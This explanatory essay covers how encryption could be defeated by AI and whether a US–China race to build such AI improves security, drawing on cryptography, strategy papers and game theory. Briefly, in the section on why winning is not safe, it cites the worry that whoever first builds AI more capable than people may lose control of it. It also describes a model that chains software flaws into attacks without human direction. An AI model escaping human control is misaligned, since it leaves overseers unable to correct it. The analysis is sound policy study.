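# AI that can defeat encryption, and whether winning the US–China race to build it improves security

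## What encryption protects and how it can be defeated

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged operators of military and intelligence systems to immediately speed up their move to new encryption, in part because AI companies had reported discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use today. Some people conclude that the United States must build an AI that can defeat encryption and computer defences before China does. The question is whether winning that race would improve security, and for whom.

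The warning was about a possible future threat. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But a great deal depends on encryption, most of it civilian. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, phone calls, chats, home Wi-Fi, cars and a city's electricity grid among the things that cryptography protects.

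### A bank connection and a software update

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website on a laptop that has never shared a secret with the bank. Every message between the laptop and the bank crosses equipment that strangers own. Both follow TLS 1.3, the set of rules behind the padlock in a browser. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* states that the connection should stay private and unaltered even if an attacker has complete control of the network.

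The simplest form of encryption is symmetric encryption, in which both parties already share one secret key. The usual choice is AES, the US government's Advanced Encryption Standard, which is fast enough to encrypt video. The difficulty is getting the key to both parties, and for most of history somebody had to carry it to them.

Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over a public channel, without a courier. In a version small enough to check by hand, a laptop and a bank publicly agree on two numbers, 23 and 5. The laptop picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The bank picks 15, does the same and sends 19. The laptop then raises 19 to the 6th power, the bank raises 8 to the 15th, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23,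 5, 8 and 19, but to find the secret she must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. That takes a minute with a two-digit prime, but nobody has published a method that would finish in any useful time with a prime of about nine hundred digits.

From the shared number both machines derive keys for AES or a similar cipher, and symmetric encryption carries the rest of the conversation.

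The laptop has now agreed on a key with another computer, but it has not yet confirmed that the computer belongs to the bank. It does this by checking a digital signature. The bank keeps a private key on its servers and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute the signature, a number based on the whole exchange so far that nobody else could have produced and that anyone with the public key can check. A company that the browser's maker trusts signs a certificate linking the public key to the bank's name.

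That evening the laptop's maker sends out a software update. The update contains no secrets, so the maker does not need to encrypt it, but the laptop must verify that it is genuine. The maker signs the file, and the laptop checks the signature using a public key that was installed at the factory.

An attacker gains something different from breaking each of these tools. If she can undo the key exchange, she can compute the shared key from a recording of the bank session and read the password and balance, even if AES is unbroken. If she can forge the bank's signature, that doesn't help her read recordings, but she can place herself between the laptop and the bank and pose as the bank while the customer is online. Breaking AES would expose the session too, along with the files on many hard disks, which are encrypted without a key exchange.

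The forged update is arguably the worst of these, since a laptop that accepts it will run whatever the attacker wrote. The weakness is also slow to fix. The NSA warned that the signature checks in firmware, the lowest layer of a device's software, may be hard to change during the device's working life, so a bad choice at purchase can mean replacing the hardware. But a forger can attack only devices that still accept the old signatures, while someone who breaks the key exchange can also read messages from years ago.

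### Why the mathematics might fail

Public-key encryption relies on a small family of problems, including the one the eavesdropper faces in the toy example. RSA, introduced in 1977, relies on factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 is harder, and the difficulty increases as the numbers grow. Elliptic-curve cryptography works like the toy exchange but replaces powers of a number with repeated steps between points on a curve, so the attacker must find how many steps separate two points. Elliptic-curve systems with 256-bit keys protect much of the internet's traffic.

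The newer US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The lattice problem can be pictured as a set of simultaneous equations with hundreds of unknowns, in which the right-hand side of each equation is off by a small random amount. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but with these errors, each step that combines equations also combines their errors, which grow until they hide the solution.

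Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because capable people have attacked them for a long time and failed. That is good evidence, but one clever paper can overturn it. LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025) write in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* that algorithms weaken and break over time as computers improve and new research changes what counts as secure. Their example is SIKE, a well-regarded candidate for the new generation of standards. Researchers broke it weeks after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to the fourth round of its competition.

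Public-key encryption is more vulnerable to AI attacks than symmetric encryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary, explains the difference using a 1995 article by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo. A symmetric cipher needs only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and almost any thorough scrambling of the input seems to provide one, so if an attack defeats one design, there are plenty of others. Public-key encryption needs a function that lets strangers communicate secretly over a public channel, and the few candidates all have a tidy mathematical structure that an attacker can try to exploit.

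Minicrypt is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which hard-to-reverse functions exist but public-key encryption does not. In that world, banks and their customers could still use AES if somebody delivered the keys by hand or through a trusted intermediary. Signatures could also survive in principle, since designers can build them from hard-to-reverse functions alone, but most signatures in use today rely on factoring or elliptic curves and would fail if those were broken.

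Nobody has shown that we live in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. The commentary suggests, without proof, that any mathematical structure regular enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be regular enough to let an eavesdropper find it. An efficient method for factoring large numbers would break RSA but would not, by itself, break lattice-based encryption.

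### What "128 bits of security" means

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength by the work an attacker must do to break it. Under NIST's definition of *security strength*, breaking an algorithm with S bits of security takes roughly 2^S basic operations. For a good symmetric cipher, 2^S is the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need around eleven trillion years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

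Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, notes that each extra bit of key length doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no work for the defender. Breaking 128-bit security therefore takes about 280 trillion times as much work as breaking 80-bit security, which NIST no longer considers sufficient.

A key's length in bits can be very different from its bits of security. An RSA key needs 3,072 bits to give roughly 128 bits of security, because the best factoring methods are far quicker than trying every divisor, while an elliptic-curve key needs 256 bits for the same level. A mathematical discovery by an AI would lower the security level by providing a better algorithm for breaking the encryption, even if the key stayed the same.

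How far an attack lowers a cipher's security level determines whether anybody's messages are at risk. A theoretical break takes less work than earlier methods but still needs too much computation or data to carry out. In 2011 cryptographers published such an attack on the 128-bit version of AES. It takes about 2^126 operations, about a quarter as many as trying every key. The attacker would also need 2^88 samples of text that the target had encrypted, which is far more data than the world's computers can store, so banks were right to keep using AES.

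A practical break recovers real keys or messages using resources that some attacker has. SIKE is a clear example, because the 2022 attack on it took about an hour on an ordinary PC.

In the wide range between these two, the attacker's budget matters. SHA-1 is an algorithm that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and software makers once signed these fingerprints instead of whole files. Finding two files with the same fingerprint, which lets a forger swap one for the other, should have taken 2^80 operations. According to AQtive Guard's *Computational resources in cryptanalysis*, a security vendor's documentation, shortcuts reduced this to about 2^63, and researchers then found such a pair using about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-chip time. A large company or a state could afford to spread that work over thousands of machines, but most criminals could not.

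The number of operations is only a simplified measure of how hard an attack is. NIST evaluates candidates for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both ordinary and quantum computers, by comparing the cost of breaking them with the cost of attacking familiar algorithms, such as searching for a 256-bit AES key. Cost can be measured in several ways, including the number of ordinary operations and the size of the quantum circuit, and a scheme must hold up on every measure NIST considers relevant. An announcement that an AI has "weakened" an algorithm therefore means little without the number of bits of security lost, the memory and data the attack needs, and the kind of machine it runs on.

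### Four ways to defeat encryption

An attacker who wants the bank customer's messages can solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption, exploit a faulty implementation, steal the key or the data from a device, or use a quantum computer.

Cryptanalysis, in the strict sense, means solving the mathematics behind an encryption algorithm. It appeals to attackers because one practical break of an algorithm opens every system that uses it. An attacker who only eavesdrops and computes also leaves no trace on the victim's machines.

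Encryption can also be defeated in a more ordinary way, through faulty implementation. If the laptop in the toy example chose its secret number from the time on its clock, the eavesdropper could guess the time and find the number without solving the hard problem. In June 2026, Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "cryptography"*, discussed RSA keys that flawed software had left open to attack, although factoring in general was no easier than before. He speculated that an intelligence agency might have planted the flaw. Such a flaw exposes only the products that contain it, and a software update can correct it, but people must also replace the bad keys.

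Attackers can also steal the data or the key instead of breaking the encryption. TLS protects data as it travels between two machines but leaves it readable at both ends, so malicious software on the laptop can copy the password as the customer types it. Stealing the key may also be easier than computing it. *If crypto keys aren't protected, they can't protect data* (Route Fifty, 2011) points out that one poor password guarding the keys can give everything away. TLS 1.3 limits the damage because the two sides make fresh secret numbers for every connection, so someone who steals the bank's long-term private key cannot use it to decrypt recordings of earlier connections. The thief can still impersonate the bank until it changes the key.

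A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers too long. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum method for factoring, and according to LaMacchia and colleagues, cryptographers have known since then that a large, reliable quantum computer would threaten all the public-key algorithms in wide use. Symmetric encryption would suffer much less, because the best general quantum search at most halves its bits of security, and doubling the key length makes up for that. No quantum computer large enough to break public-key encryption exists, and guesses about when one will vary widely. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* puts practical quantum computers years or even decades away, while experts cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*,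 a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, thought 256-bit elliptic curves might be open to attack within a few years.

"An AI that can defeat encryption" could refer to any of these. An AI might find a new factoring method, or search code for faulty implementations and for zero-days (flaws that the maker does not know of and has not fixed) that would let it break into a laptop. It might also design better algorithms for a quantum computer, though someone would still have to build the computer. In June 2026 Schneier thought AI's effect was entirely in software, changing computer security but not advancing cryptography. The disclosures behind the December warning suggest that this division is now less clear. It is still useful for judging a race, though, because the winner would gain something very different from a flaw in one product than from a break in the algorithm that all products use.

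### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper who cannot read the bank session today can record it and decrypt it later. The recording includes the numbers that the laptop and the bank sent each other in the open, which are all she needs to recover the key once someone solves the underlying mathematical problem or builds the quantum computer. TLS 1.3 uses fresh secret numbers for each session, but this does not protect the recording, because she can compute them without having to steal them. Intelligence officials call this practice "harvest now, decrypt later."

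US agencies have warned of this threat since at least 2023, when NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* said that attackers could target sensitive data now and decrypt it later. In December 2026 the NSA stated that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information. It published no evidence, and outsiders have little means of checking because copying traffic leaves few signs. The claim is still easy to believe because storage is cheap and the decrypted data could be very valuable. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also says that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere follow this practice.

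Who should worry depends on how long their data must stay secret. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued that the two American statements of 2 December sounded so different because well-implemented encryption faces no immediate, widespread threat, yet some of today's traffic will still be sensitive when a break arrives. If data must stay secret for x years, its owner will take y years to replace the old encryption, and an attacker will be able to break that encryption in z years, then some of the data is exposed when x + y is greater than z.

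A bank password that the customer changes next month needs protection only until then, while an informant's name may need it for 25 years. If replacing the current encryption takes 5 years and an adversary can break it in 15, the password is safe but the informant's name is not. Replacing the encryption faster would protect only messages that have not yet been sent, and any that an adversary has already stored would remain at risk.

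A country that breaks an encryption scheme can read its archive of intercepted traffic as well as current traffic. Even a short lead could therefore have some value, and a country that came second could also benefit.

### Whose security, and what counts as winning

The claim that winning the race "improves security" can mean that the country with the capability becomes safer, that its rival does, or that everyone who relies on the same systems does. One of these groups can become safer while another becomes less safe. If an American laboratory found an efficient way to solve the elliptic-curve problem and the government kept it secret, American intelligence could read much more foreign traffic, which may make the United States safer. China would be less safe, and if Chinese officials suspected this, their response would matter to Americans too. Meanwhile, banks and hospitals in both countries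 would keep using the broken algorithm, and their security would depend on nobody else finding or stealing the method. If the laboratory published the method instead, the intelligence gain would shrink as people replaced the algorithm, and the replacements would protect both Chinese and American users.

The NSA faces this conflict internally because it is responsible both for intercepting foreign communications and for protecting the government's own. An official who says that a discovery is good for national security may mean that it helps with interception or that it helps with protection.

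"Winning" is also ambiguous. In most arguments about the race, it has its ordinary sense of getting the capability first. But it might also mean being the first country whose banks, weapons and power stations no longer depend on anything the new AI can break. Both ideas appear in the NSA's joint statement with its two partner agencies, which described American leadership in AI as "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure" and promised hardened systems for a time when criminals and adversaries would have such AI too. The United States could win in the first sense but not the second if it discovered the break and was still running vulnerable equipment when China, having started later on the mathematics, had finished replacing its own.

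## The case that being first makes a country safer

Most Americans who want their country to win the race mean that it should get the AI before China does. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion, and critics dispute all five.

1. An AI that can defeat encryption and computer defences is possible, perhaps within a few years. Critics question whether AI can solve the mathematics behind encryption, and how much it can achieve by breaking into software instead.
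2. If the United States does not build it, somebody else will, most likely China. This would be false if the two governments could agree on limits and check that both kept to them.
3. The first country to have it can read its rivals' secrets and disable their systems while repairing its own weaknesses. Whether that is true depends on how long a lead lasts, how quickly a country can replace its encryption, and whether it can repair its own systems without also helping its rival. The record of past codebreakers is relevant here too.
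4. A rival's monopoly would be worse than one's own. People who accept this may still disagree about whether it is true for everyone or only for the country making the argument.
5. Therefore a country should race to be first. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject this step, because racing may create dangers of its own.

Nobody has publicly shown that the capability exists. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Hindustan Times, the NSA's December warning concerned a different discovery from the highly theoretical one that the AI company Anthropic had published that week, and its significance is unclear. Supporters of racing can reply that a serious possibility is enough, because replacing encryption takes years and a government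 that waits for proof will start too late.

### What the first country would gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most ambitious claims about what a lead would bring. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that billions of superintelligent AI systems, meaning ones much smarter than the best human scientists, could make a century's progress in military technology in less than a decade. He argues that forces without such help would soon be hopelessly outclassed.

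His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition of about the same size, but with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI makes decades of progress possible in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

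The war with Iraq is good evidence that a technological lead of decades wins battles. It doesn't show that AI would create such a lead, and Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress. China, unlike Iraq, also has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's answer to this is far more speculative than the rest of his case. He says that better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and that missile defences could stop any missiles that were still launched.

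In one version of his argument, a lead of only a few months could be enough. The earliest superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's military by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI also expect superintelligence to give a "decisive, and possibly permanent" strategic advantage to whoever first builds and controls it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They want a national project to develop what they call denial capabilities, which they say would let the United States stabilise the international situation. The details are blacked out in the published report, so outsiders cannot judge whether these capabilities would work.

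The US government makes a less dramatic case, in which the leader gains mainly because other countries build on its technology. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which Asia Times quotes, compares the contest to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan describes cyberattacks as a danger that the most powerful models may pose. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) picks out the section on government testing of those models for such risks.

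Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the starkest version of this argument at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. The newspaper thought he was aiming at Americans who object to data centres in their neighbourhoods, which would explain why he stressed the stakes but was vague about what China would do with its lead.

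Most of the ten defence and cybersecurity experts Svab consulted for The Epoch Times thought the situation might be less apocalyptic than Bessent suggested, but they didn't play it down. McDaniel Wicker, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, compared the moment to having the atomic bomb after the Second World War and warned that China would press any large advantage.

None of these arguments depends on encryption. Aschenbrenner's chapter lists hacking alongside robot armies, drones and new weapons of mass destruction, but never mentions codebreaking. If he is right about superintelligence, the leading country could probably defeat encryption as well. But a fast way to solve the elliptic-curve problem would not alone give a country better tanks or an economy that grows by tens of percent a year. Using the Gulf War to argue for a race to break encryption means applying a conclusion about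 a much more powerful technology.

### What it would gain in hacking and codebreaking

The claims about cyber operations are narrower, and people can already check some of them. In Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution’s Outsized Impact on Deterrence*, Rob Kittinger of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies argues that China must not reach superintelligence first, because the winner could easily launch devastating cyberattacks. He doesn't explain how the attacks would work. He also suggests physically isolating the systems that command US forces, a precaution that would be worth taking whichever country was ahead.

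Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a more concrete version of this argument. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain several together into an attack without human direction. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

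A list of previously unknown software flaws is useful to an attacker until the software's maker fixes them, so being first can help a country by letting software makers see the list before attackers do. According to Anthropic, access to the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their systems, and planned to do the same with smaller ones. If China had been first, those banks might have learned of the flaws from an attack.

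This is probably the best evidence that a lead improves security. It calls for some caution because Anthropic supplied the Firefox figures and would benefit commercially from the limits on Chinese rivals that it recommends. The benefit in this example also comes from repairing software, which a country can do without attacking anyone, and the repairs protect Firefox users in China too.

Breaking encryption would let a country read a rival's messages, both new and stored. Warning of an attack, or knowledge of what a rival will accept in a negotiation, is very valuable to a government. An American agency that kept the break secret could also move the government's most sensitive networks to post-quantum cryptography without revealing the break, because the NSA already recommends that move as a defence against quantum computers.

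Reading a rival's messages does not disable its power stations. To do that, an attacker would have to forge the signatures on software updates or break in some other way. Supporters who rely on codebreaking alone can reasonably promise better intelligence for some years, but not the military dominance Aschenbrenner describes. A country should therefore accept correspondingly less risk to be first.

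### Using a lead to slow down and bargain

Some supporters want a lead partly because it would give the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could do that and still be ahead, but a country with only a two-month lead would probably rush on for fear of what its rival was doing.

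He doubts that a treaty could provide the same extra time. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a country that secretly built more would not have gained much. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win everything. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

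In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related proposal for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chains, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Its lead would give it military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, even its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei compared the plan to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

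In May 2026, Anthropic was still arguing for bargaining from strength. It argued that democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Bessent said that month that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading.

But a promise made from a position of strength is hard to believe. China would have to give up competing and trust a country it could no longer resist to keep sharing benefits and staying out of its affairs. It might prefer to attack the leader's data centres while it still could, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first to be tremendous. The plan also needs a long lead. The Miami Herald reported that in April 2026 Bessent put American AI just three to six months ahead of China's.

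Theft could remove even that advantage. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. They describe how the United States could lose the race while ahead. In their scenario, an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, secretly sabotages the laboratory's further work and gives the stolen technology to its own companies. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, but the danger they describe does not depend on every detail being correct.

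Theft may be a worse problem for codebreaking, because a new method of breaking a cipher might fit in a few pages, while a thief who wants a large AI model must copy an enormous file and then find the computers to run it. CBS News notes that any such methods the laboratories discover may be vulnerable to theft. If Harris and Harris are right about security, speeding up American research before securing the laboratories could give China the capability sooner.

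### Beijing's reasons for racing

Chinese leaders have reasoned similarly for years. In 2016 Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. In its 2017 AI plan, the government described the technology as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030.

In public, Chinese speakers usually talk about preventing American dominance. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank in Beijing, accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, in remarks carried in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He added that this was why China was so committed to AI leadership. Gao was not speaking for the government, but his reasoning is the American argument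 with the countries swapped: a rival is seeking a dangerous monopoly, so China must lead.

The official reply to the American Action Plan was milder. Beijing issued its own plan, which warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies and promised to share open-source models with developing countries. TRT World points out that sharing them also serves China's interests. Free models undercut American companies that charge for theirs, and countries that adopt them come to depend on Chinese technology.

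China's fear of American superiority in cyber operations draws on past experience. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents about American surveillance. He told a Hong Kong newspaper that the agency had hacked targets in China, including Tsinghua University in Beijing. Press reports in 2014, based on his documents, described how the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. Other documents showed that the agency had worked to weaken commercial encryption. These disclosures gave Chinese officials reason to believe that an American lead would leave China exposed, even without a theory of superintelligence.

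Chinese authorities have since made several public accusations against the NSA. In 2022 they accused it of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Outsiders can do little to check these accusations, and Beijing has a motive to publicise American hacking while denying its own. It is also unclear how much any of this influenced China's AI policy, since Chinese leaders wanted to rely less on foreign technology well before 2013. Still, the accusations make people in China more receptive to the argument for racing.

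American successes can also give China a reason to hurry. After Mythos Preview appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic quoted the remark as a sign of American strength, but a Chinese reader could just as easily take it as a reason to move faster.

### Why "losing is terrible" does not mean "winning is safe"

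Suppose American security is 8 on a scale of 0 to 10 today. If China alone gets the new capability, it falls to 2. If the United States alone gets it, American security falls to 6, because others may steal the method, China may retaliate, and American systems remain vulnerable until their owners repair them. In this example, winning is far better than losing but still leaves Americans less safe than they are now. Bessent's remark, if true, shows only that losing would leave Americans very unsafe.

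Supporters of racing reasonably reply that a relative advantage is enough. If somebody is going to build the capability anyway, a country can't keep the security it has now. It will lose some if it gets there first and much more if a rival does, so a sensible government tries to be first. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument. He expects an extremely volatile period even if the United States leads, but calls a healthy lead by democracies "probably the safest path" through it.

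The reply succeeds if the capability really is inevitable and if racing doesn't change the value of winning. Suppose the United States has a 50 percent chance of being first if it moves carefully and an 80 percent chance if it races. If winning is worth 6 and losing is worth 2, moving carefully gives an average score of 4 and racing gives 5.2. But if the rush leaves laboratories insecure or the AI poorly tested, winning might be worth only 4. Racing then gives 3.6, which is worse than moving carefully, even though winning is still better than losing. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour racing, but a supporter of racing also has to argue that haste won't greatly reduce the value of winning.

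The value of a relative advantage also depends on the threat. In a war, or in a crisis where each side is trying to frighten the other, a country benefits from being able to do more damage and survive more than its enemy, even if it has become more vulnerable in absolute terms. But a hospital facing a ransomware gang needs software without security flaws, and it is no safer if Chinese hospitals have more of them.

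In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security, even if only American interests count. He objects mainly that nobody yet knows how to control AI more capable than people, so whoever builds it first may lose control of it. Harris and Harris favour a national project but accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable. This worry is weaker for codebreaking, at least once the method exists, because a new way of factoring large numbers is a procedure that its owner can choose whether to run. The AI that discovered the method might still be hard to control.

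### Whether it matters which government wins

If a government considers only its own country's interests, the argument for being first works equally well for the United States and China. Officials in each country would rather hold the capability than have the other hold it, so neither side can use the argument to persuade the other to stand aside. To show that an American victory would be good for the rest of the world, supporters also need to make a claim about how the two countries are governed.

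Some American politicians treat it as obvious that being first would make their country safer. Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a report on Senator Jim Banks' website. Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup, whereas a ruler with obedient machines might never lose power. He trusts democracy because he does not know which values are right, and thinks that a society open to argument and competition can correct its mistakes.

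A government that can defeat encryption and read every private message can find its critics before they organise. Courts, elections and a free press make it harder for a democracy to use such a power, but those checks work poorly on secret programmes. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had been collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it. These corrections came only after years of collection and a leak for which the government charged Snowden with crimes.

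Some of the people who want democracies to lead accept that this is a problem. According to The Decoder, the central demand of Amodei's January 2026 essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Harris and Harris want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. If the winner's safeguards are what make its victory good for others, a government that weakened its safeguards to win would also weaken the argument that it should win.

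Other countries have their own reasons to doubt that an American lead would make them safer. In 2013 the German government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, although Germany was a close ally. A German official could reasonably prefer an American monopoly on codebreaking to a Chinese one and still feel safer if neither country had the capability.

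## The case that the race makes both countries less safe

Critics of the race think Americans and Chinese have the same reason as the Germans to want neither government to have the capability. Their argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. As a result, even two countries that only want to be left alone can end up poorer, better armed and more frightened.

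Missile defence, for example, can threaten a rival. If the United States could stop every Russian missile, it could attack Russia without fear of retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that worry about American missile defences helped lead Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. He gives the example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

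### Offence, defence and telling them apart

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell the two apart.

Offence has the advantage if attacking is cheaper than defending. If one dollar spent on attack cancels out three dollars of defence, a state that only defends will fall behind. Offence also has the advantage if whoever strikes first is likely to win. Each side in a crisis must then worry that the other is about to strike. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage can matter as much as the truth. In 1914 Europe's generals expected quick attacks to succeed and hurried to mobilise before their enemies could. Trenches and machine guns then stopped most attacks on the Western Front for nearly four years.

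A fortress is clearly defensive because it can't cross a border, so neighbours have little to fear from a state that builds one. A tank can be used to defend a town or seize it, so an observer who counts a state's tanks learns little about what that state intends.

Jervis called a world "doubly dangerous" if offence has the advantage and nobody can tell it from defence. Peaceful states then have to arm as an aggressor would. If offence has the advantage but can be told apart from defence, a peaceful state can at least show that it isn't preparing to attack, and it gets some warning if a neighbour is. If defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

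An AI that searches software for flaws makes it very hard to tell offence from defence. Suppose an American laboratory uses one to examine a common internet router and reports a flaw that lets an outsider take control of it. The manufacturer could use the report to fix the flaw, and the NSA could use it to break into Chinese networks. A Chinese spy who stole the report would still not know whether the laboratory meant it for the manufacturer or the NSA. Published repairs are some evidence of good intentions, but a country that publishes fifty repairs could be keeping five other flaws secret for its own use.

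It is less clear which side has the advantage. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must close all of them on every machine. But the defender can search the code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers. That would require AI to reliably do the work that now overwhelms defenders, and defenders to keep up with new flaws and tactics. Many organisations don't keep up. If a hospital takes six months to install a repair, attackers have six months to use the flaw, however quickly an AI found it.

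A stock of zero-days also gives its owner a reason to act early, because somebody may soon fix the flaws if both countries have AI that finds them. An agency that expects to lose its best way into a rival's network has a reason to use it in a crisis rather than wait.

A country that can read its rival's encrypted messages gains most by keeping that ability secret, so it has less reason to strike first. But the rival would see no sign that anyone was reading its messages, and its main defence, replacing its encryption, would take years. Chinese officials who only suspected that the United States had broken their encryption would therefore have to act as though it had.

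### A game with four outcomes

Game theory can show why two governments might race even though both would prefer not to. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose whether to build the capability and keep it. The table scores American security from 0 to 10 for each combination of choices. China's scores are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters more than their exact values.

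| What happens | American score if a monopoly is the best outcome | American score if a monopoly is worse than neither having it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States builds it | 9 | 6 |
| Neither builds it | 8 | 8 |
| Both build it | 4 | 4 |
| Only China builds it | 2 | 2 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by building whatever China does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if China refrains, and 4 instead of 2 if China builds. The same is true for China, so both build and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by refraining.

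The right-hand column uses the scores from the earlier example, in which an American monopoly was worth only 6 because of theft, retaliation and unrepaired systems at home. With these scores, the race is an assurance game. If China refrains, the United States does better by refraining too. It builds only if it expects China to build.

The United States should refrain only if it thinks the chance that China will also refrain is better than even. At even odds, refraining and building both give it an average score of 5. If losing were worse, and scored 0 instead of 2, the chance would have to be better than two in three. Warnings like Bessent's, that nothing else will matter if China wins, therefore make racing more attractive even to officials who would prefer that nobody had the capability.

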